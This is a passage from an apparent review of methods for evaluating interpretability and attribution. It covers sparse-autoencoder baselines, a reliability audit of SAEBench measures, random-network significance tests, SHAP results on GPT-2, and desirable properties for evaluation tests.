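Korznikov and colleagues conclude that restricted SAEs match trained ones, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing and 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability. But the probing and editing scores come from different variants, the first with a frozen decoder and the second with a soft-frozen decoder. Interpretability was also much lower with a frozen encoder, where only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

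Across two designs, two language models and three layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so "match" is too strong for the wider results too. The remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs are equally good, because there were only three runs of each.

The editing score also needs a baseline of 0.5 rather than 0. In principle, an edit that did nothing would score 0.5, because it would fail to change Paris's country to Japan but would leave its language unchanged. On Llama 3 8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder explained no variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained version. This small gap is weak evidence about random features, since the trained SAE could hardly edit anything either. For Gemma, the table shows the frozen decoder only slightly above 0.5, while the soft-frozen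 one matches the trained SAE.

### How random are the random baselines?

The restricted SAEs learn more than their names suggest because they all train on real activations. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still has about 170 million weights to train. It can learn to detect French text, for example, and represent it with an arbitrary direction.

Some tests use only the encoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE so that each feature added another feature's direction. This ruined the reconstruction but didn't change the probing and interpretability scores. A baseline with a frozen random decoder therefore randomizes the part that these tests don't use, although the frozen decoder does affect what the encoder learns.

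For probing, the frozen encoder is the real random baseline. When the probe used the five most useful features instead of one, the frozen encoder scored 0.731 against 0.849 for the trained SAE, a gap of 0.118. Chanin also tested an SAE with entirely random weights, adjusted to have the usual number of active features, and found almost the same gap (0.744 against 0.858). The random SAE also scored clearly lower than the trained one on interpretability (0.694 against 0.790) and far lower on editing (0.291 against 0.697).

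The soft-frozen decoder has more freedom than a cosine of 0.8 suggests. A random direction r in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given feature f, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. But training can turn it into

0.8 r + 0.6 f

which still has a cosine of about 0.8 with r but now has one of about 0.6 with f. Korznikov and colleagues prove that the permitted directions almost certainly never come within a cosine of 0.8 of an arbitrary feature. That is correct, but 0.6 is already about 29 times the typical random value. Even under their strictest limit, 0.95, a direction could reach a cosine of about 0.31 with a feature. Probing and editing scores fell only slightly under that limit, to 0.637 and 0.681.

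The experiments therefore show that an SAE can do well on these tests without learning its directions freely, though not that it can do well without learning at all. This is a serious problem for using the scores to argue that the learned directions are the model's own. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than of SAEs. They recommend training all three versions alongside any new design and comparing them on each measure separately. This is useful as long as the evaluator checks which part of the SAE each measure depends on.

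### Auditing the benchmark

Chanin examined six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. Four of them cover interpretability, editing and two versions of probing, and the other two test the effect of removing features. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), a classifier learns to recognise professions from data in which, for example, every doctor is male. The evaluator removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), the evaluator removes the features that matter most to a classifier for one profession and checks that classifiers for other professions still work. The standard setting for both is to remove ten features.

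Chanin sets out five requirements for a measure:

- It rises with the true quality of the SAE, where that is known.
- It rises as the SAE trains.
- It gives nearly the same score when repeated with a different random seed.
- It separates different SAEs by more than its own fluctuations.
- It ranks SAEs the same way when a setting that shouldn't matter changes.

No single experiment can check all five, so the audit has three parts. The first repeats each measure five times on one SAE. The second compares scores with the true quality of 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data. The third follows other SAEs throughout training.

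The repeated runs show how large a gap between two SAEs has to be before it means anything. If s is the standard deviation between runs, and each SAE is evaluated once, the smallest reliable difference is

2.776 · √2 · s ≈ 3.93 s

The factor √2 is there because both scores contain noise. The factor 2.776 comes from the t-distribution at the 95% level, and is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

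| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
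| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

For TPP with the standard ten features, the mean score is 0.025, which is smaller than the smallest reliable difference of about 0.04 given by the same formula.

In the comparison between trained and partly random SAEs, the interpretability scores of 0.87 and 0.90 came from single runs on 200 features per SAE. When Chanin used 200 features instead of the usual 1,000, the standard deviation was about 0.010, so a gap would have to be at least 0.04 to be reliable. The gap here is only 0.03, which is too small to tell whether the trained SAE was slightly better or no better.

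Even a gap above the threshold may not show that one design is better, because retraining the same design produces a different SAE. Chanin trained four similar designs three times each. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished differences between the designs from chance variation, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On single-feature probing with five datasets, a different design scored best in each of the three rounds of training.

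### Two measures that get worse with training

SCR and TPP did badly in the other two parts of the audit. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained. With the standard ten features removed, SCR still fell for two of four SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens. Choosing between checkpoints of those two SAEs by SCR would therefore favor the less trained one.

This requirement is open to question, though. In principle, a score could fall during training because the features were getting worse. Training reduces reconstruction error, but the synthetic experiments by Korznikov and colleagues show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features.

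The synthetic part of the audit helps settle this for SCR. The table shows Spearman correlations between each score and how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. It includes only tasks about features the SAEs were large enough to learn.

| Measure | Setting | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | 16 features | 0.49 |
| SCR | 10 features removed | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 features removed | −0.64 |
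| TPP | 10 features removed | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 features removed | 0.60 |

With 500 features removed, better SAEs got lower SCR scores, so the fall during training is probably a fault of the measure. Even with ten removed, a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. The evidence on TPP is less consistent. With 500 features removed, TPP scores fell during training but rose with the accuracy of the directions. They were also negatively correlated (−0.49) with whether features were active at the right times, a second measure of quality.

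Chanin recommends avoiding both measures and finds probing on 113 datasets the most reliable of the six. This is good advice for comparing encoders, but the probing score stayed at 0.881 when the decoder was shuffled, while SCR and TPP fell to about zero. Probing therefore can't detect an SAE whose decoder directions are all wrong, so someone who plans to edit a model with those directions needs another test.

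Probing scores also reach a ceiling. On the synthetic data, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single features when the probe could use 16 SAE features, although the average cosine between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Separating the better SAEs would require a benchmark with harder concepts.

### Random networks as a null hypothesis

A comparison with one random network doesn't show how much random networks vary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes turning the comparison into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the finding could have come from a network without the learned computation that it is supposed to explain. The researcher chooses a score for the finding, applies the same method to B randomized networks, and computes

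p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If three of 100 do, p is 4/101, or about 0.040. Adding 1 to both counts keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of networks. Using more networks makes smaller values of p possible and real differences easier to detect.

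The paper applies the test to BERT, using linear classifiers that read a review's sentiment from the activations of each layer. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 randomly initialized copies of the model. At the usual 5% level, this means that for every layer at least five random networks did as well. For recognising parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

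The other layers can still contain information about sentiment or grammar. Much of it is already available from the words themselves, and random layers pass it on, so high accuracy isn't evidence that training put the information there.

The right null hypothesis depends on the claim. Randomizing all the network's weights tests whether training matters at all. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the other layers tests whether those layers add anything to the embeddings. Randomizing a single block of layers tests whether the finding depends on that block. A partly trained checkpoint can show whether the finding depends on later training.

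The choice of score matters just as much. In the largest model that Heap and colleagues studied, average interpretability would probably not distinguish the trained network from random ones, but the entropy of features in late layers might. Both results could be correct, because average interpretability measures whether features are easy to describe, while entropy measures whether they respond to more than single words.

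Many of these tests take little compute, because a researcher can apply the same method to randomized networks without any training. SAEs are an exception, since each random network needs its own trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs each took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so 20 random networks would take about 240 hours for a single layer.

A small p-value also doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. In the example, either one feature or two could perfectly reconstruct the activation (1.2, 1.6). If both descriptions beat those from random networks, the test gives no reason to prefer either. The paper considers this the deeper problem, and recommends reporting all the explanations that fit equally well or running tests that could distinguish them, such as changing one feature and observing what happens.

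### Size and direction of effect

Even if the features are right, an attribution method may score them wrongly. Xie and Al-Moubayed, whose results for sentiment words appear above, also compared attribution scores with the measured effects of 116 SAE features in GPT-2. They first trained two probes, a linear classifier and a small neural network, to predict from the features whether a film review was positive. They then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input to explain the probes.

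To measure a feature's effect, they raised its activation at the last word of a sentence and recorded how this changed GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They then checked whether features with larger scores, ignoring signs, had larger effects, and whether positive scores went with effects towards "wonderful". The two checks can give very different results, as with signed and unsigned saliency maps.

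| Probe | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | **0.256** | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | **0.410** |
| Neural network | SHAP | **0.279** | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | **0.278** | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

These are Spearman correlations, and those in bold remain significant after correction for the number of tests. SHAP partly predicted the size of effects but not their direction, while the simple probe weight partly predicted their direction but not their size. When the researchers used random sets of 20 features instead of all 116, none of 150 tests remained significant after correction.

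For the neural network, the three attribution methods agreed much more with each other (0.42 to 0.80) than any of them did with the measured effects. They all explain the same probe, so their agreement is poor evidence that they have found what GPT-2 relies on.

The formula for the linear probe suggests why SHAP gets the direction wrong. A feature's average SHAP score is

w · (m − b)

where w is the probe weight, m is the feature's average activation in 2,000 test sentences and b is its average in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the sign of m − b is largely a matter of chance. Suppose w is 2, m is 0.50 and b is 0.52. The score is −0.04, but raising the feature still pushes the probe towards "positive". The poor result for direction is therefore evidence against using averaged SHAP scores to predict what raising a feature will do, not against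 SHAP in general.

Scores for individual sentences avoid some of this problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed computed them for 100 sentences and compared them with the effect of switching off each feature. At first the individual scores seemed far better than the averages at predicting size, but this was mainly because they showed which features were active. Switching off an inactive feature has no effect. Among active features only, the results were:

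| Probe | Score | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Individual | 0.202 | 0.144 |
| Linear | Average | 0.285 | −0.311 |
| Neural network | Individual | 0.077 | 0.094 |
| Neural network | Average | 0.371 | −0.438 |

Individual scores were better for direction, and averages were better for size with the neural network. With the linear probe, the two didn't differ significantly for size.

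A correlation of 0.14 is still weak, but the attribution method may not be the cause. The scores explain a probe, while the effects are changes in GPT-2's own output. The probe may rely on features that contain information about sentiment but that GPT-2 doesn't use when choosing between "wonderful" and "awful". SHAP's values are exact for the linear probe, so any error in explaining that probe comes from how the scores are interpreted. Also measuring how the same interventions change the probe's output would show how much of the mismatch comes from the scores and how much from the probe.

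## What the tests share, where they differ, and which properties to demand

When attribution scores don't match measured effects, as with SHAP on GPT-2, the cause may be the attribution method, the model it explains or the test itself. This ambiguity affects all eight groups of tests. The groups differ in what counts as correct, which determines how much their results can prove.

| Test | Taken as correct | A pass shows | A failure shows | Main source of error | Cost |
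|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomizing the weights | Scores should change with the weights | The weights affect the scores | Two different models get similar scores | Choice of images and similarity measure | Very low |
| Class tests for training examples | The top example should share the test item's class or subclass | The examples look plausible | The top examples come from other classes | Influential examples need not look similar | Low |
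| Removing parts of the input | The measured change in output | The scores predict this kind of removal | They don't predict it | Replacement values, unnatural inputs | Low, but high with retraining |
| Planted cues and built models | The cue or circuit the researchers built in | The method finds it in this model | The method misses it in this model | The model may not work as intended, or may be unlike ordinary ones | Moderate |
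| Retraining on subsets | The outputs of retrained models | The scores predict the effect of changing the data | They don't, or the effects don't add up | Random seeds | Very high |
| Selecting, filtering and tracing data | Success at the task | The method is useful for this task | It isn't useful for this task | Success through other cues, such as word overlap | Low to high |
| Finding faults | A planted or measured behaviour | The explanation helps this investigator | It doesn't help this investigator | The investigator's skill, traces left by planting | Moderate to high |
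| Testing sparse autoencoders | Known features, or a lead over a random baseline | The features match the known ones or beat the baseline | They do neither | Baselines that still learn, tests that ignore the decoder | Moderate to high |

The tests need very different amounts of computation. A randomization test needs one extra map for each image, while the linear datamodeling score (LDS) usually needs 100 to 500 retrained models. A test's popularity is a poor guide to its quality. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to evaluate explanations without human participants. It counted 119 proposals for comparing explanations with a dataset's known answers, 75 for removing inputs in order of their scores, ten for retraining and five for randomizing weights. But the 119 include comparisons with human annotations, which tend to measure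 plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Rejecting, confirming and being useful

A sanity check gives much stronger evidence when an attribution method fails it than when the method passes. Suppose half of a group of new methods are sound, and 95% of the sound methods and 60% of the unsound ones pass a check. A method that passes has a 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60) = 61% chance of being sound, up from 50%. A method that fails has a 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40) = 11% chance of being sound.

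This works only if sound methods rarely fail. If just 60% of them passed, the chance would stay at 50% whatever the result. The class tests have this weakness when the goal is to estimate influence, because a correct estimate can rank an example from another class first.

A ground truth test can confirm that a method is accurate, but only for the quantity, model and data in the test. In the two-investment model, the gradient gives the sensitivities exactly, yet it ranks the investments in the opposite order from their contributions. Similarly, a high LDS confirms that the scores predict how retrained models respond on average to large changes in the data, but not that they explain one deployed model's mistake. Anyone who applies the result to another model has to argue that the two models are alike in the ways that matter to the method.

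Success at a task shows that a method is useful for that task, whatever the reason. BM25, for example, can find a source to cite even if the model learned the fact elsewhere.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues for treating claims about how AI systems work as statistical and causal claims. On this view, a good score supports a method only if a worse method would probably have scored lower. An evaluation needs nine properties to show that.

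### A stated claim and target

"Faithful" is too vague to test on its own. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attribution scores as faithful to a model if they predict the effects of a specified set of interventions to within a specified tolerance.

If we score each word in the review "Not bad, fun cast" by the effect of removing it, the scores are faithful for removing one word at a time but not for removing "not" and "bad" together. Their prediction for removing both words is off by 0.5, far more than a tolerance of 0.1.

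The evaluator should also state the target, such as one trained model or the average of many. To check that the claim is specific enough, the evaluator can ask a colleague who hasn't seen the results which outcome would refute it. The credit notices show most clearly why this matters, because two defensible meanings of "principal reason" would give the applicant different reasons.

### Agreement with known answers

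A test should give high marks to correct attributions. Researchers can check this by taking a model whose correct attributions they know and scoring those attributions as if a method had produced them. Chanin did this for sparse autoencoders, and on one measure the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. *AttributionLab* showed a similar problem with the insertion test. When unfamiliar colours disturbed the network, the test's ranking of methods had almost no correlation with the known answer.

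Without this check, a low score could mean that either the method or the test is wrong. A single known answer isn't enough either, because a test may work for one kind of model behaviour and not another. With the planted words, for example, a method that found a single decisive word often missed pairs of words.

### Separation from random and model-blind methods

Methods that can't be right, such as random scores, an edge detector or the hypothetical WeightNoise, should also score low on a test. Dembinsky and colleagues describe two more: a map that highlights the whole image, which leaves out nothing relevant, and an explanation that consists of the same concept for every input, which is perfectly consistent. Including such methods in an evaluation takes almost no extra work and would show, for instance, that random scores get a nearly perfect result on top-k cardinality.

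*Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (2021) sets a stronger requirement, that maps based on a reasonable theory should score higher than random ones on every input. It reports that random maps tended to score higher than certain real methods on some removal metrics. This is a useful warning, but the rule assumes that a reasonable theory leads to a good map. Some established methods may really be worse than random in a particular setting, as the plain gradient was in experiments by Hooker and colleagues. The comparison is safer when the correct attribution is available, because a test that scores random maps above it is clearly flawed.

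### Known noise

Suppose two attribution methods score 0.62 and 0.58 on a filtering task, and five repeated runs of one method have a standard deviation of 0.02. If each score comes from a single run, the smallest reliable difference at the 95% level is

2.776 · √2 · 0.02 ≈ 0.08

so the difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. Now suppose each score is the mean of five runs. Averaging reduces the noise, and ten runs also give a better estimate of the deviation, which lowers the factor from the t-distribution to 2.306. If the deviation is still 0.02, the smallest reliable difference is

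2.306 · √(2/5) · 0.02 ≈ 0.03

and the method that scored 0.62 is reliably better.

The repeated runs need to vary everything that would vary in practice. Repeating only the final measurement would miss differences between training runs, which can change how methods rank. When Chanin retrained four similar autoencoder designs, a different one came first on a probing test in each of three rounds.

Comparing many methods can also produce false differences. Ten equally good methods form 45 pairs, and at the 95% level about two of those pairs would appear to differ by chance. The original dead salmon study demonstrated this kind of mistake, which researchers can correct for by requiring stronger evidence when they make more comparisons.

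### Power to separate good methods

A test with little noise can still fail to distinguish good methods. With five runs of each method and a standard deviation of 0.02, a true difference of 0.04 would be detected about 80% of the time, but a true difference of 0.02 less than a third of the time. Finding no reliable difference is therefore weak evidence that two methods are equally good. This affects the comparison between trained and partly random autoencoders, which used three runs of each.

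More runs don't help if every good method gets nearly full marks, as happened with probing in Chanin's synthetic experiment.

Researchers who know the correct attribution can measure a test's power by corrupting that attribution in steps. They might shuffle 10%, 20% and 30% of the scores and check that the test ranks the less shuffled versions higher, with differences larger than the noise. A test that can't distinguish these versions won't detect equally small differences between real methods.

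### Stability under arbitrary settings

A ranking is weak evidence about the methods if it depends on an arbitrary setting. Picard and colleagues found such dependence across 11 replacements for deleted pixels. A researcher can adjust an arbitrary setting until the preferred method wins, and Seth and Sankarapu (2025) warn in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* that these settings make evaluations easy to manipulate, intentionally or not.

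*Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes a more relaxed view of replacement values. It treats an attribution's dependence on the value as a fault only if researchers leave the value unreported or present their result as the only correct one, because changing the value changes the question. This is convincing for a credit decision, where comparing an applicant with a borderline applicant is a different question from comparing them with a strong one. It is less convincing for images, since few users of a saliency map want a comparison with either grey or average-coloured pixels.

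The evaluator can repeat the test with every setting a reasonable critic might choose, then report how much the ranking changes. Choosing the main setting before seeing results also makes manipulation harder.

### Realistic inputs and models

A model's response to an input unlike anything in its training data may reflect the input's strangeness more than how the model normally works. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore allows only interventions that the model was trained to handle. For example, an evaluator may mask words only if the model trained on masked text. This largely solves the problem, but only for models whose developers planned for the test. For other models, evaluators can compare the network's internal activations on altered and ordinary inputs, as Picard and colleagues did.

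The model needs to be realistic too. Gradient × input did by far the worst on a network whose weights were set by hand to compute a logical OR, but about as well as LIME on a trained network. Planting a rule can also damage a model. Many of the models in *Pando* became worse at conversation. Evaluators can check for this by comparing the altered model with the original on ordinary tasks, and by planting the same behaviour in more than one way.

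### Independence from what the method was tuned on

A method's developers may choose its settings, or its whole design, to do well on a particular test. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law to warn that a measure may stop being reliable once someone optimizes for it. Their example is counterfactual methods, which produce altered inputs that would have led to a different prediction. These methods often search for plausible inputs close to the original, and evaluators then measure how plausible and how close the results are.

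An evaluator can test a method with a metric, a dataset and a model that played no part in its development. Rival methods also need the same opportunity for tuning, since changing one setting tripled the LDS of one version of influence functions.

### Gain over simple baselines

The purpose of comparing against model-blind methods, such as word overlap, also depends on the test. A high score for word overlap means that a test of faithfulness is faulty, but in a practical task word overlap may simply be the best method.

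The evaluation should therefore compare the attribution method with the best low-compute alternative for the task, as well as with random scores. In *DATE-LM*, a classifier that never used the model chose better pretraining data than the gradient methods, with far less compute. In *Pando*, a simple program that used only ten decisions did about as well as an investigator with gradients. In audits, the alternative is usually to ask the model questions or try more prompts. If the attribution method isn't better than the alternative, the extra compute is hard to justify, even if the method's scores are accurate.

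### Where the properties conflict

More controlled tests are often less realistic. A network with hand-set weights has a known answer, but it is unlike ordinary networks, for which no answer is known. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) argues that an evaluation should leave the model unchanged, use ordinary inputs, provide a correct answer and have a metric that detects small errors. These requirements can conflict, because removing pixels makes images unnatural and retraining on the altered images changes the model.

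One way to make the test images more realistic is to train a model to respond to a planted trigger, a pattern that controls its prediction. The evaluator takes an image with the trigger and replaces the highest-scoring pixels with those from the same image without it. The replacement pixels are natural, and the evaluator knows which pixels belong to the trigger. However, training the model on the trigger makes it different from the one a user wants to explain.

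Yang and colleagues give their benchmark 3.5 out of 4 on these criteria, and give deletion, remove and retrain (ROAR), and the weight randomization test 2 each. These ratings deserve some scepticism because they chose the criteria and graded their own benchmark. The randomization test also loses a point for changing the model, which it does by design.

Reducing a test's noise can conflict with measuring its stated target. Averaging over many training seeds makes an LDS more reliable, but less specific to the particular model that someone may want to understand. Tailoring a test to its use can also make it easier to manipulate. Seth and Sankarapu want metrics that adapt to fields such as medicine and finance and also resist tampering, but every adaptation adds a setting that someone could tamper with.

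In such cases, running two tests with different weaknesses is usually better than settling for a single compromise test. If a method finds a planted cue in a controlled model and also predicts the effects of small changes in the real model, the two results are unlikely to share an error.

### How published lists compare

Three recent publications offer their own lists of properties, each for a different purpose. Dembinsky and colleagues sort evaluation metrics into 41 groups by how they work, then mark which of seven desirable properties of an explanation each group assesses. They want explanations to be faithful, concise, plausible, quick to compute and available for every prediction. Explanations should also stay the same when someone repeats the method and change little when the input changes little.

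Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose that anyone who introduces a new metric fill in a short form stating what property the metric measures, what it assumes, how they validated it and when it fails. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* has a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. It covers the model and output, the input units, the replacement value, the method's settings and mathematical guarantees, and the evidence that the scores are sound.

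| Property | Review | Card | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated claim and target | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement with known answers | Partly | No | No |
| Separation from random and model-blind methods | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Known noise | No | Yes | Partly |
| Power to separate good methods | No | No | No |
| Stability under arbitrary settings | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Realistic inputs and models | Partly | Partly | Partly |
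| Independence from tuning | Yes | Partly | No |
| Gain over simple baselines | Yes | No | No |

None of the three covers how small a difference a metric can detect. This matters in the checklist's own example, which reports an infidelity of 0.012 for an explanation of a credit-risk model but gives no result for a rival method or for random scores, so a reader can't tell whether 0.012 is good. Dembinsky and colleagues likewise complain that few metrics across the field come with a threshold for a good explanation.

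The card's most useful field is "gaming risk", which is for explaining how a method could score well without being any better. In a completed card for the deletion test, Gipiškis and Kurasova write that a method could pick pixels whose removal makes the image look unnatural, so that the model's confidence falls for the wrong reason. Even careful documentation like this can easily mislead, because the card calls such a result a "high" score, although a small area under the curve is the good result in deletion. The form has no field for which direction is better.

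### One ruling criterion, or a choice that follows the use

Dembinsky and colleagues call faithfulness the foundation of evaluation, arguing that an explanation that doesn't have to be correct can be completely arbitrary. They rank consistency and stability next, then brevity and plausibility, and treat speed and wide coverage as a bonus, though they accept that some uses need different priorities.

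Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, conclude that no single metric is enough and argue against relying on faithfulness alone. They compared attributions that explain why a model is uncertain, using eight metrics for properties such as correctness, repeatability and compactness. They also cite Tomsett and colleagues' finding that faithfulness metrics can be unreliable.

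That finding is a good reason to measure faithfulness in several ways, but not to replace it with compactness. Schiller and colleagues also combine their metrics into an overall score, which may hide the most important failure. A method that scored 0.2 for correctness and 1.0 for both repeatability and compactness would average 0.73, although its explanations would be mostly wrong.

Shanklin and colleagues offer a better argument against treating a single metric as decisive. They distinguish disagreements about what faithfulness means, disagreements about choices that its definition leaves open, and measurement errors. More data can reduce measurement error, but it can't determine whether an evaluator should test single factors or combinations. Only the purpose of the explanation, the institution's rules and the interests of the people affected can justify that choice.

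Researchers could use "it depends on the use" as an excuse to pick a favourable test. Shanklin and colleagues' own example also shows that the use may not settle every choice. Still, the two positions are largely compatible. Anyone who claims to explain how a model reached its answer needs evidence of faithfulness, and the use determines which kind. Someone who only wants a good filter for unsafe data makes no such claim and can judge the filter by its results.

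### From cheap tests to costly ones

Zhang and colleagues note that comparing scores with the real effects of interventions is rigorous but often takes too much compute, while practical tasks are easier to run but often don't generalize. It therefore makes sense to start with cheap tests and use expensive ones only for the methods that remain:

1. Write down the claim, the target, the main settings and the result that would count as failure. Choose the simple baselines at the same time.
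2. Run the sanity checks that the claim requires, such as randomizing the weights, and include random scores and a model-blind method. Reject a method only if a sound one would have passed.
3. Intervene on the real model. For input attributions, remove parts of the input with several replacements. For components, patch their activations. For training data, train for one more step on the top examples, remembering that this favours gradient methods.
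4. Train models with the same architecture on similar data with planted cues, confirm that they use the cues, and check whether the method finds them. Include cues that depend on combinations or on something being absent.
5. For training data, retrain on random subsets, with at least two seeds for each and a correction for noise. If the real model is too large, use a smaller one and treat the result as indirect evidence.
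6. Try the method on the actual task against the best simple baseline, over repeated runs. If people or AI investigators will use the explanations, include a group that doesn't get them.

A developer who cares only about the task can skip the steps between the first and the last, but someone who plans to publish claims about how a model works shouldn't.

The order also depends on whether we are evaluating a method or a single explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that tests on altered or specially built models evaluate the method in general, and only tests on the original model and its actual predictions show whether a particular explanation is good. A doctor who relies on the map of a single scan therefore needs a test result for that map as well as a good average result for the method.

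### When the results disagree

Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A disagreement between two methods is real only if it remains after several checks. The paper advises researchers to confirm first that both methods explain the same output in the same units, then to compare their replacement values and their definitions of a missing input, and finally to check each method's approximation error against a slower, more accurate calculation.

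When tests disagree, it is often because they evaluate different claims. If influence functions have a high LDS but fail the class tests, their scores are still suitable for predicting the effect of removing data, but their top examples may not convince users. If a method filters data well but has an LDS near zero, it may be a good filter, but nobody should present its scores as causes of the model's answers. In removal tests, a conflict can itself be informative. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* finds that, after correcting for how much information each method removes, the results show whether a method picks out a compact set of sufficient evidence or a broader range.

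If the claims are the same, the next things to check are noise and unrealistic conditions. Suppose a method finds planted cues but does badly on a removal test that replaces pixels with grey. The evaluator can repeat the test with other replacements and check whether the altered images produce unusual activations. If the method does better when the altered images look more natural, the grey pixels probably caused the poor result. If it doesn't, the method may work only for cues like the planted ones.

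Counting how many tests favor each method is a poor way to settle the remaining disagreements, because several tests can share the same flaw. Deletion and comprehensiveness both remove the highest-scoring inputs, so their agreement adds little evidence. Gipiškis and Kurasova instead ask researchers to state which property takes priority and why. In their example, deletion overrides insertion when the purpose of a safety audit is to find the features a model can't do without.

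When explanations of an important decision disagree, the best way to settle the disagreement is to experiment on the case itself. If one explanation attributes a loan refusal to late payments and another to credit use, the lender can correct each entry in the applicant's file, separately and together, and rerun the model each time. This shows which corrections would have changed the decision, and it takes only a handful of runs when few factors are in dispute.
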